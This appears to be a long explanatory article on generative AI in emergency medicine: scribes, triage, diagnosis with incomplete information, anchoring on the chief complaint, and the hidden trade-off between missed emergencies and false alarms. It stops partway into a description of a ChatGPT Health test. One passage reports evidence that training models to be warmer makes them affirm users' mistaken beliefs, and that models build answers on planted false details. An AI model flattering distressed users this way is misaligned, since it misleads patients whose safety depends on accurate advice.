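# Opaque generative models in urgent life-and-death decisions with incomplete information

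## What changes when a generative model advises in an emergency

A generative model is a computer model trained to produce text, images or other content. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hospitals, emergency call centres and members of the public now use these models to help with questions on which a life may depend. In most professional settings the model is used for decision support, meaning that it provides information or recommendations and a person formally makes the decision.

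Emergencies strain that arrangement because waiting for more information, or for a review, itself causes harm. Generative models are also opaque, in that the people concerned cannot tell, in the time they have, why a system gave its answer. A nurse with a full waiting room cannot check a doubtful suggestion against the records and the literature, as a doctor with a free afternoon could.

### One arrival, from first words to decision

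*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a consumer chatbot about a headache that began the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, was the worst of her life, or came on as she lifted a suitcase. Those details would point to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. The chatbot never asks about them and assigns her to routine follow-up. Suppose instead that she walks into an emergency department.

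Someone first takes her history, asking what is wrong and when and how it started. A nurse normally does this, but a chatbot or voice agent can now handle part of this conversation, sometimes before the patient has left home. *AI scribes* help enter the history into the record. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes how the software transcribes the consultation, extracts the medically relevant parts and drafts a note, which the clinician checks and edits.

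The next step is triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need help. Many American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent than it is. A model can propose the level, or run in the background and flag ratings that look wrong. Last, a physician examines the woman and decides whether to scan her, treat her or send her home. A model can suggest diagnoses and tests at this stage.

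An early omission affects the later steps. If nobody asks how fast the pain came on, the note won't include it, and a rating or recommendation based on the note won't account for it. The physician who reviews the final suggestion may find it consistent with the record, even though the record is incomplete.

The role that designers give the model also matters. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on language models in human decisions and distinguished 17 recurring roles. When they tried different roles on real diagnostic cases, the choice of role could change both the model's output and the decision. The term "decision support" therefore covers quite different arrangements.

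### From a fixed score to generated text

Hospitals used software and paper scores to estimate danger long before language models. A simple early-warning score gives points for breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure and temperature, then adds them up. A statistical version multiplies each input *x* by a fixed weight *b* and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

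Anyone who has the weights can redo the calculation and see which input changed the result. The hospital picks a decision threshold, the estimated probability above which the system recommends action. That choice depends on how many times worse people consider a missed emergency than a false alarm.

It is easy to confuse such a score's discrimination with its calibration. Discrimination is how well the score ranks dangerous cases above harmless ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect). Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Among patients with a stated risk of 10%, about one in ten should turn out to have the condition. A score can rank patients very well and still state twice the true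 risk for every one of them.

The older methods are limited by their input. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* points out that traditional machine learning relies on structured data, while much of what clinicians know about a patient is in free text. Some older models also combine so many inputs that they are hard to interpret, so the difference in transparency between them and generative models is one of degree.

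A large language model takes the free text directly. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The computation runs through the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training has set. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

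P(y₁ … y_T | x) = ∏ P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

A generative model often chooses its words partly at random, so the same note can produce different answers on different runs. Wording can also affect the answer. Chappidi and colleagues cite work in which a change of pronoun or syntax altered the output.

The model generates an urgency level in the same way as any other phrase. If the answer includes "90% certain", those words are also generated text and need not correspond to any calculation of how often such patients turn out to be bleeding. Sivanathan and colleagues attribute this problem to training, in which developers first teach a model to continue text plausibly and then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. They argue that neither stage represents how much worse a missed catastrophe is than an unnecessary scan. This is a broad claim about training methods that companies disclose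 only in part. A developer could in principle reward caution directly, but a fluent answer gives no assurance that any developer has done so.

Missing information is harder to notice in a prompt than in a fixed score, and in an emergency this may be the largest difference between them. A fixed score has a box for blood pressure, and an empty box is visible. Because a prompt has no boxes, the text that reaches the model looks complete even when the woman doesn't mention the suitcase.

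### Three sources of opacity

Some opacity comes from withheld information. A vendor may keep private its training data, the standing instructions it places before each conversation, the model version in use and the system's test results, though a contract or law could require it to disclose them. Buyers can withhold information too. Seattle's fire department analysed medical emergency calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). That system may not have been generative, but callers who didn't know about it had no reason to ask how it worked.

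Even with full disclosure, the model itself would still be hard to interpret. An engineer with every parameter would have billions of numbers, and no single one of them stands for "sudden onset". Many models write out a chain of thought, a reasoning text that comes before the answer, but its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer, is uncertain. Sivanathan and colleagues do not trust a model's account of its own reasoning and want evaluators to score the model's behaviour instead.

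The remaining source of opacity is lack of time. A reader could check a summary against its sources, or follow a page of reasoning, but not before the decision is due. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in Stanford's emergency department who used an AI scribe spent a median of 152 seconds of their shift documenting each patient. The median note ran to 8,628 characters, which is about 1,400 words or six minutes of ordinary reading. Some of a note comes from templates that physicians know by heart, so they may not need to read all of it. Still, two and a half minutes is little time to trace each sentence back to what the patient said.

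The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. A long technical file from the vendor helps a hospital choose a product, but at the triage desk it adds to the material that staff have no time to read.

### How urgency, missing facts and irreversible harm combine

Missing information is normal in medicine, and clinicians usually fill the gaps over time by asking again, repeating an examination or seeing how the patient is the next day. Errors are normal too, and clinicians often treat a first answer as provisional and correct it later. In an emergency, they have no time to gather the missing information before acting, and a wrong guess may cause harm that a later correction can't undo.

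Sivanathan and colleagues write that a trained clinician faced with a sparse history considers more diagnoses, investigates at a lower level of suspicion, and asks for more information before deciding. Each of these steps takes time or equipment. Over-triage takes staff and scanners from other patients, whose cases become more urgent as they wait. A department therefore cannot take these steps for everyone, and missing information is most useful when it is hardest to get.

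The obvious safeguard is abstention, in which the system declines to answer and hands the case to a person, but it is subject to the same pressures. On the San Diego County sheriff's non-emergency line, when the AI cannot tell what a caller needs, it puts the caller in a queue for a dispatcher. *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that on one day in March 2026, callers waiting for a dispatcher were on hold for 128 seconds on average, down from 211 seconds a year earlier. That wait does no harm to someone calling about a barking dog, but two minutes is a very long time for someone who has called the wrong line about a person who is not breathing.

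People who review model output in a hurry are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice too readily or to miss what it does not flag. Fluent prose may make this worse. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model responses to decision-support prompts on five-point scales. Average ratings for plausibility and for how readily one could act on the response fell between 3.4 and 4.2, but the average for whether the response showed its assumptions, sources or reasoning was 2.43. The exact averages deserve little weight because the raters agreed poorly, scoring between 0.04 and 0.23 on a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Their low agreement is also a problem for any plan that relies on a reviewer to spot a weakly grounded answer.

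This is relevant to override, a person's actual power to stop, reverse or replace what a system recommends or does. A nurse may have the right to reject a rating but have neither the time nor the grounds to do so.

### Where the models are in use

Note-writing is the best-documented use of generative models in emergency departments. Stanford physicians used Microsoft's AI scribe, DAX Copilot, in 1,881 of the 10,344 encounters (18.2%) that Preiksaitis and colleagues analysed from February 2025 to March 2026. After statistical adjustment, using the scribe was associated with 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation per patient during the shift. Physicians chose when to use it, and did so with younger and less urgent patients on average. The study excluded the resuscitation area, and none of the eight patients at the highest urgency level had an AI scribe, so it provides little evidence about time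 savings for the sickest patients. In a review of the wider literature, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence from emergency departments was mostly observational, and that the notes were generally accurate but had errors and clinically relevant omissions.

Research on rating urgency with language models is still largely retrospective. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, evaluated several models on 39,375 past patients of a university hospital in Thessaloniki. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested a model supplied with guidelines and similar past cases alongside real triage notes from one hospital. The model agreed with expert consensus about as well as expert nurses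 did and roughly halved over-triage, but the paper calls for prospective trials at several centres before anyone relies on this approach. For AI triage support more broadly, there is evidence from live use. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation in which nurses with such a tool identified critically ill patients more accurately, though that result may not carry over to generative models.

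Diagnosis has attracted the most attention. Black Enterprise's *Emergency Room Study Reveals AI Outperformed Doctors* reports on a study in the journal *Science* that tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, on 76 real cases from a Boston hospital. With the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a nearly correct one in 67% of cases, compared with 50 to 55% for physicians. With more information, it reached 82%. Sivanathan and colleagues object that clinicians had already gathered and organised the facts, and that o1 was not significantly better than physicians at including diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. Theirs is a position paper, and eight of its thirteen authors list Atman Labs as an affiliation, but the objection concerns the design of the test and holds regardless.

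Trials with real patients have mostly avoided emergencies. Sivanathan and colleagues describe one in which the conversational system AMIE took histories from a hundred urgent-care patients. Clinic staff had first screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and a physician supervised throughout. Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a systematic review of 4,609 studies up to late 2025, of which nineteen were prospective randomised trials with real-world data.

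Patients can reach some systems without a clinician in between. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, shortly after saying that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school, tested it with invented cases and found that it rated emergencies as less urgent than they were. Hospitals are also putting models on their telephone lines. In a pilot at Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina, a voice agent cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported in December that the institute would extend the agent to all eight of its sites.

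American 911 call centres use AI widely, but mostly for supporting tasks. According to Carey (2026), in *Survey*, 42% of them are using, piloting or evaluating it, so the figure includes centres that don't yet have a working system. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that, among centres that had already adopted AI, one in four used it to transcribe calls live, 19% used it for translation and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

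911 centres around Atlanta use the RapidSOS platform for translation, caller location and live video, according to CBS News' *AI-powered 911 technology changing emergency response across metro Atlanta*. Police1's *Smarter, faster, safer*, which is favourable to the product, reports that software from the company Prepared transcribes calls in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, and fills in an incident summary within seconds. Dispatchers act on this generated summary during live emergencies. In San Diego, the AI answers only the non-emergency line, and dispatchers still take every 911 call. Some emergencies may still reach the AI, because callers choose which number to dial and some will misjudge their situation.

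Other uses have so far only been announced. A June press release from Motorola Solutions (2026) describes AI agents for translation and "pre-dispatch intelligence". KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* gives 4 December 2026 as the launch date for an assistant that will handle routine calls. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that the city uses AI to train its operators and review recorded calls, and that its director of emergency communications has promised real-time tools without naming them.

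A more modest example comes from disaster response in Norfolk, Virginia, where an AI system on the non-emergency line has answered questions since September 2026 about whether residents need to evacuate before a storm and where the shelters are. In WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), the manager of the city's 911 centre says he does not expect AI to handle emergency calls during his career. For military staffs, Nias and colleagues used prompts about questions such as whether an approaching object is a ship and whether to engage an adversary's vessel or retreat. They wrote these as test cases, and the results do not show what any navy does.

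## How models handle missing information

The woman with the headache could have said how quickly her pain came on if anyone had asked. A generative model that works from her first message may never receive that fact, because it can produce an answer without asking for it. Tests of models on incomplete information have had mixed results. In one, a model given brief emergency records named the right diagnosis more often than physicians did. In another, models rated urgency far less accurately than clinicians who read the same conversations.

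### What a gap does to the answer

If the woman types "I've had a headache since yesterday", the model generates its answer from the tokens of that sentence and its standing instructions. A fact that nobody mentioned has no token, so it cannot enter the calculation directly. The model may still produce a question such as "How quickly did it come on?", because that is one possible continuation. The likelihood of a question depends on the model's training and instructions. An instruction to reply with a single number from 1 to 5 makes one very unlikely.

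Probability theory offers a standard for what the silence should do to the estimate. The risk of a bleed, given what the woman has said so far, is an average over the two ways the pain could have started:

P(bleed | said) = P(bleed | sudden, said) × P(sudden | said) + P(bleed | gradual, said) × P(gradual | said)

In an invented example, one in ten patients who send such a message had sudden pain. The risk of a bleed is 20% if the pain was sudden and 0.2% if it was gradual, so the average risk is about 2.2%, or one patient in 46. Anyone who assumes the pain was gradual because the message doesn't say it was sudden would estimate the risk at 0.2%, or one in 500.

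The result depends heavily on the one-in-ten figure, which depends on why the detail is missing. If a nurse asked and the woman said the pain came on gradually, the chance that it was sudden drops close to zero. If nobody asked, the chance stays at one in ten. A short note may not show whether anyone asked.

A language model could in principle learn to interpret missing details correctly, but its training text may teach it to misinterpret them. People who write up medical cases usually know the diagnosis already and include the details that matter, so if they don't mention a sudden onset, there probably wasn't one. This explanation is conjecture, since companies publish little about their training data, but it fits some of the observed behaviour. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test by Auger and Scott (2026) with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With complete histories, models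 of this type reached the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the researchers cut the history to 20% of the information, the share of answers in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The range of possible diagnoses did not widen, although it should have with so little information.

### Unknown, untold and misreported facts

A decisive fact can be missing because nobody knows it yet. Before the scan, neither the woman nor the hospital staff know whether a blood vessel has burst, and asking questions won't settle it. The staff have to run the scan or act on the risk without it.

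The speed of onset is different because the woman knows it but has not told anyone. Staff could learn it within seconds by asking, which makes an untold fact the easiest kind to recover, as long as someone can answer. If the patient is unconscious and came alone, staff have to treat it as unknown.

The model can also receive incorrect information. The woman might wrongly say that the pain built up slowly, or a relative might name the wrong medicine. A check for missing items will not catch these errors. Staff can find them only by comparing the report with another source, such as a measurement, an old record or a second witness.

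Models are vulnerable to false details. Sivanathan and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers planted an invented laboratory value, physical sign or diagnosis in the prompt. In 50 to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguard, the model built its answer on the false detail instead of flagging it. On another benchmark of 10,932 questions, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when researchers added a plausible falsehood. Clinicians also sometimes accept false values without question, so these percentages are hard to judge without a human comparison.

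Patients often misreport symptoms by playing them down. Someone who writes "it is probably just stress" is interpreting the symptom as well as reporting it. A triage nurse would normally treat that remark as a reason to ask more. Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to be warmer can make it more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user is distressed.

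### When the facts arrive later

Triage nurses learn about a patient bit by bit, but most tests of models use the finished record. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle information that arrives gradually. They used language models to turn 425 records from a research database of emergency visits into conversations between a nurse and a patient. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50 conversations.

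Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index at five checkpoints. The first came after four utterances, enough to cover the chief complaint (the patient's reason for coming). The others came after each further quarter of the conversation. The nurse in the transcript asked all the questions, so the models only had to use the answers.

The researchers scored the ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones:

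κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / 16

Here O_ij is the share of patients whom the model puts at level *i* and the reference puts at level *j*, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Rating a level 1 patient as level 5 carries sixteen times the penalty of rating them as level 2. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

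With the full record, the six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored between 0.32 and 0.47 after the opening of the generated conversations, and between 0.33 and 0.46 by the end. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on full records, fell from 0.39 to 0.35 during the conversations. Most of the changes between the opening and the end were small enough to be due to chance, but no model clearly improved. Srirag and colleagues also tried turning on the models' reasoning modes, telling them to plan before answering, and taking a majority vote over five answers. These measures brought small gains at best and often made the ratings worse.

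The researchers deleted and moved parts of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Deleting parts from the middle had little effect on the final rating, but deleting the opening lowered the score by up to 0.21 at the first checkpoint. They conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, meaning that the models base their rating on the first piece of evidence and adjust it too little for later evidence.

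"Anchoring" may be the wrong word for this problem, given some of the researchers' own results. When they moved the opening exchange to the end, the final scores recovered, so its content seems to matter more than its early position. When they removed the opening, scores at the end of the conversation were only 0.01 to 0.09 below normal, evidently because the models could work out the complaint from later remarks. The ratings still did not improve as facts accumulated.

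The models could extract the later facts. When the researchers hid the opening and asked for the chief complaint, the models produced phrases close to the real one. Claude and GPT also agreed on more warning signs in the most urgent generated cases (3.8 per conversation) than in the least urgent (1.8). The trouble came in turning those facts into a rating. For the four models with public parameters, Srirag and colleagues measured the surprisal of the correct level:

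S = −ln p(correct level | conversation so far)

Higher surprisal means that the model gave the correct level a lower probability. In the generated conversations, average surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first and last checkpoints, so the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of about two to six. Agreement barely changed, so the models probably became more certain of ratings that were already wrong. In the clinician-written conversations, surprisal rose for three of the four models and fell for the other.

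Srirag and colleagues measured the models' outputs. They did not probe the internal layers, and they do not explain where in the computation the evidence is lost. Finding this out would take further experiments, such as training simple classifiers on the internal activations at each checkpoint, or swapping activations between an early checkpoint and a late one.

In a further test, the models and three clinicians could either rate the patient at each checkpoint or wait for more information. On 50 of the generated conversations, the clinicians tended to wait until late before rating and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The models gave most of their ratings by the halfway point, and the best model scored 0.30. One clinician had two years of emergency experience, another had one year and the third had three months.

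The clinicians' near-perfect agreement with the database's reference levels is odd, because those levels come from nurses' first assessments, which *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* describes as prone to mistakes. Perhaps the software that generated the conversations made the intended level easier to recognise than it would be in real life. If so, the models missed cues that were obvious to the three clinicians.

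The models did better on the conversations that clinicians wrote, with final scores of 0.48 to 0.63. These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 conversations, but they suggest that the generated dialogues exaggerate the drop from full records. In both sets, the models did not improve with more information and tended to rate the most urgent patients too low, although having to choose one of five levels may contribute to the low ratings. The models also agreed with one another more than with the correct answer, so a second model would often repeat the first one's mistake.

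### Whether a model asks

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if the model asked for the information it lacked. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that current models do not do this reliably, and they again attribute the problem to training. A model that reaches the right diagnosis from a complete history has learnt the connection between sudden pain and a bleed, but it lacks what they call "the objective to ask", because its training did not specifically reward finding out a dangerous fact that the patient had left out.

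Sivanathan and colleagues rely mainly on a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which involved 1,298 members of the public and three older models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). They report that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers supplied a prepared description. When members of the public had to describe the problem in conversation, identification fell below 34.5%. People with a chatbot did no better than a control group without one.

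Missing information doesn't explain all of that drop. The right condition often came up during the conversation, but the person didn't use it in their final decision. In those cases the model already had enough information, so better questions would fix only part of the problem.

The link between training and behaviour is also weaker than Sivanathan and colleagues suggest. Models do many things that nobody set as a separate training goal. If a missing objective were the whole explanation, an instruction to ask questions should largely solve the problem. But Li and colleagues found with MediQ, their 2024 benchmark of interactive clinical questioning, that prompting a model to gather more history can lower diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%, a result that Sivanathan and colleagues cite themselves. Similarly, in the sequential triage study, the nurse asked the questions and the models still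 did not turn the answers into better ratings. Models seem to need skill in choosing questions and using the answers, as well as a training objective that rewards asking.

A better interview can make a model's diagnosis much more accurate. Sivanathan and colleagues describe SymptomAI, a randomised study by Breda and colleagues (2026) with 13,917 people. Some of the AI agents interviewed users systematically about their symptoms before offering a diagnosis, while others let the user lead. The interviewing agents did better, and their lists of diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who worked from the same dialogue. The clinicians could not ask the patient their own questions, so the comparison does not show that the agents interview better than a doctor. Sivanathan and colleagues accept that developers can build questioning into a system, as the study shows, but note that the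 evidence concerns everyday illness rather than rare emergencies.

Decision theory gives a precise account of which question to ask. Let *d* stand for a decision, such as scanning the patient or sending her home, and let *U* be the expected benefit of that decision. The value of a question *q* is the expected benefit of the best decision after hearing the answer *a*, minus the benefit of the best decision now:

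V(q) = Σ_a P(a | q) × max_d U(d | a) − max_d U(d)

A question is useful only if its answer could change the decision. In an emergency, it must also be useful enough to justify the delay.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Boutilier showing that always asking the question with the highest value at each step can fail. Suppose a department has a bad rule, under which it scans a patient only if she reports both sudden pain and a stiff neck. Neither answer alone can change the decision, so each question has a value of zero, and a system that looks one step ahead asks neither. Asking both could save her life. A good interviewer has to plan several questions ahead under time pressure, which a longer chat does not guarantee.

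### Good diagnoses from brief records

The strongest evidence that models can work with little information comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the *Science* study of 76 emergency patients in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o the patients' records at three points: on arrival at triage, after the emergency physician's first evaluation, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two attending physicians worked from the same cases, and each participant could list up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from a model, scored each list from 0 to 5 for closeness to the true diagnosis.

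At triage, the model scored 67% (51 patients), against 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two physicians. The differences were statistically significant at triage and at the next stage, but not at admission. The raters gave the same score only 54% of the time, so the percentages are less certain than they look. They could rarely tell which lists came from a machine, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the model's lead.

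With the extra information available between triage and admission, the two physicians improved by 24 and 20 percentage points, while o1 improved by about 15. Because o1 started higher, it had less room to improve, so this is weak evidence of a difference in how well they used new facts. The pattern does fit a simple explanation for o1's lead, that broad medical knowledge helps most when the record contains few clues.

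Sources disagree about who wrote the triage notes. Sivanathan and colleagues say that physicians wrote them, while Srirag and colleagues count the study among those that used records completed by triage nurses. Brodeur and colleagues write only that the unstructured data came directly from the health record. Either way, a trained person had already met the patient, decided what to ask and chosen what to write down. "Limited information" here means a short professional note, which may contain an important detail that a patient's own long message omits.

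Sivanathan and colleagues quote the study's remark about clinicians who "clean up" cases as if it described the emergency records, but the remark concerns existing benchmarks, including several of the study's other experiments. The result on dangerous diagnoses also comes from one of those other experiments, in which an early version of o1 included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, across 18 teaching cases. The difference from physicians was not statistically significant, but with so few cases, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The study gives no equivalent figure for the 76 emergency patients, so it remains unclear whether o1 caught the dangerous conditions among them.

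Other limits are more serious. The comparison physicians specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. They and the model worked only from text, without seeing how ill the patient looked. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues accept this and call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

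*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* claims more generally that language models cope with missing data better than traditional machine learning does. Its test set of 1,000 patients deliberately included incomplete records, but the main scores combine complete and incomplete ones. Two of the traditional methods could not use the chief complaint because it was free text. BioBERT, an older and much smaller language model that could use it, scored a weighted kappa of 0.57. GPT-4o scored 0.56 with a plain prompt. Its score rose to 0.65 only when the researchers added 40 similar past patients to the prompt, so much of its advantage came from these local examples.

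With the same plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.92 on case studies from the Emergency Severity Index handbook and 0.56 on the hospital records. The handbook cases have full descriptions and carefully chosen answers, while the hospital records have short complaints and labels that nurses assigned in a hurry. The gap in scores reflects both the amount of information in the cases and the quality of the labels.

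### When the physician sees more than the record

In Thessaloniki, Nedos and colleagues gave seven models each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if recorded. They compared the models' ratings with those of the 25 physicians who had triaged the patients. Agreement was highest for DeepSeek, with a weighted kappa of 0.467, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 0.465. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402 in the results table, although the abstract gives about 0.467. GPT-5 scored 0.258 with extended reasoning and 0.176 without.

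The physicians could examine the patients, but the models had only what the physicians wrote down. Nedos and colleagues argue that the information was still comparable because the models received any vital signs the physicians recorded. But a physician also notices grey skin, laboured breathing or a patient who cannot sit still, and may rate the patient accordingly without recording any of it. The models did best where the complaint points to a specialty. Claude Sonnet 4's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong assignments and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87 for referrals to ophthalmology and 0.19 for referrals to the shock room, where the sickest patients go.

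In the Thessaloniki records, vital signs were missing mainly for patients with clearly minor problems, because physicians had not taken all their measurements. A missing blood pressure was therefore mild evidence that the patient looked well. For the woman with the headache, the missing detail would have revealed the danger. A system that always treated missing data as alarming would rate many of the Thessaloniki patients as too urgent, while one that always treated it as reassuring would send her home. To handle both cases, a system would need to know why each detail was missing, which neither kind of text normally records.

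The Thessaloniki scores measure how closely the models agreed with physicians, not whether the models were correct. The researchers did not follow up on the patients, so a model may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with a physician. A kappa of 0.47 is too low to justify letting a model triage alone, but it does not measure how many patients the model would have harmed.

### Why the results can all be true

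The four main studies differ in who selected the facts, what the model had to produce and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Who selected the facts | What the researchers scored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | Clinicians writing the record | Up to five diagnoses | Physicians with the same records |
| Nedos and colleagues | Physicians at triage | Urgency level | Physicians who saw the patient |
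| Srirag and colleagues | Nurse and patient in a scripted conversation | Urgency level | Reference level, and clinicians with the same text |
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | The relevant condition | People without AI |

The trial with the public and the Boston study are the easiest to reconcile. In the Boston study, the model received a note that a professional had written from the patient's account, while in the trial no professional had prepared the information. A model can be very good at interpreting facts that a professional has selected and still do badly when it depends on an untrained person to select them.

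The Boston and Thessaloniki results differ partly because making a diagnosis and judging urgency are different tasks. In Sivanathan and colleagues' example, the chatbot lists a subarachnoid haemorrhage among the possibilities when prompted, but still assigns the woman to routine follow-up. Her case would be a success on a test where the right diagnosis can appear anywhere in a list of five, but a dangerous failure on a triage test. The human comparison also differs, since the Boston physicians had only the text, while those in Thessaloniki had the patient in front of them.

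The Boston study and the sequential triage study are harder to reconcile, because both compared models and clinicians on the same text and reached opposite results. The newer models did worse, so the models' age does not explain the difference. The form of the text probably accounts for some of it. Srirag and colleagues found much higher agreement when models received the same cases as finished records instead of conversations, even though the conversations contained enough information for clinicians to rate the cases well. The task may account for the rest. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to present the same real patients as both records and conversations, and score the diagnosis and the urgency level each time.

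Until someone does that, the evidence is better for some uses than for others. A model that offers extra diagnoses after a nurse has taken the history does roughly what o1 did in Boston. A chatbot that takes the first message from a frightened person at home has to gather the facts itself and then judge how urgent the case is. Results on both tasks so far are poor or come from patients who were not in danger.

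## The unstated trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms

Some uncertainty remains when an emergency decision is due, however good the questions were. A recommendation to go to hospital or stay at home therefore combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgement of how much worse a missed emergency would be than a false alarm. An opaque model usually gives the recommendation without stating either. Researchers can check the estimate against what happened to patients, but not the judgement, because it depends on what people value.

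In the Mount Sinai test of January 2026, ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies in the main analysis. Other researchers have since attributed that result partly to the format of the test, or to an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary hospital visits. These explanations call for different fixes, and choosing between them is hard without seeing how the product works.

### From a probability to a decision

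Let *p* be the probability that a patient has an emergency. Let C_FN be the cost of missing it (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of sending in someone who didn't need to come (a false positive). If the patient stays at home, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If the patient goes in, it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Going in is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the decision threshold:

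p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio *r* = C_FN / C_FP, because dividing the threshold's numerator and denominator by C_FP gives 1 / (1 + *r*).

Suppose a man with chest pain has a 12% chance of an emergency. If a missed emergency is five times as bad as a false alarm, he should go in only when that chance is above 1/6, or 16.7%, so he waits. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and he goes in. Among 100 patients like him, 12 have an emergency and 88 do not. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, keeping them all at home causes 60 units at the first ratio and 120 at the second, while sending them all in causes 88 at either ratio. The decision changes at a ratio of about 7.3 to 1, even though the man's chance of an emergency is still 12%.

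Based on her first message, the woman with the headache had about a 2.2% risk of a bleed. Sending her in makes sense only if a missed bleed is at least 45 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, which is not an absurd ratio for a condition that can kill. Asking her how quickly the pain came on would be much easier, but the formula leaves out that option because it compares only two actions.

The formula also assumes that the probability is right and that each type of error does the same amount of harm in every case. But a false alarm does more harm when the waiting room is full, and a missed emergency does more harm when treatment works only in the first hours.

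### How one answer hides two judgements

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that no single weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms is right for everyone. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably weigh them differently. Hospitals already make such choices in their protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks, where they accept many false alarms to miss few cases.

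Staff using a fixed score can look up its threshold. A language model's advice to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" doesn't show how much higher the risk would have had to be for the model to give more urgent advice. The implied trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms may come from the model's training, the company's standing instructions or the wording of the question.

A reader also cannot infer the trade-off from the answer. If a model tells the man with chest pain to wait, it may have estimated his risk at 12% and weighted a missed emergency 5 times as heavily as a false alarm, or estimated his risk at 2% and weighted a missed emergency 10 times as heavily. If the advice is wrong, correcting it would mean changing the weighting in the first case and improving the risk estimate in the second.

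### The test of ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product through its ordinary web page within days of its launch. They wrote 60 vignettes from 30 medical scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory values.

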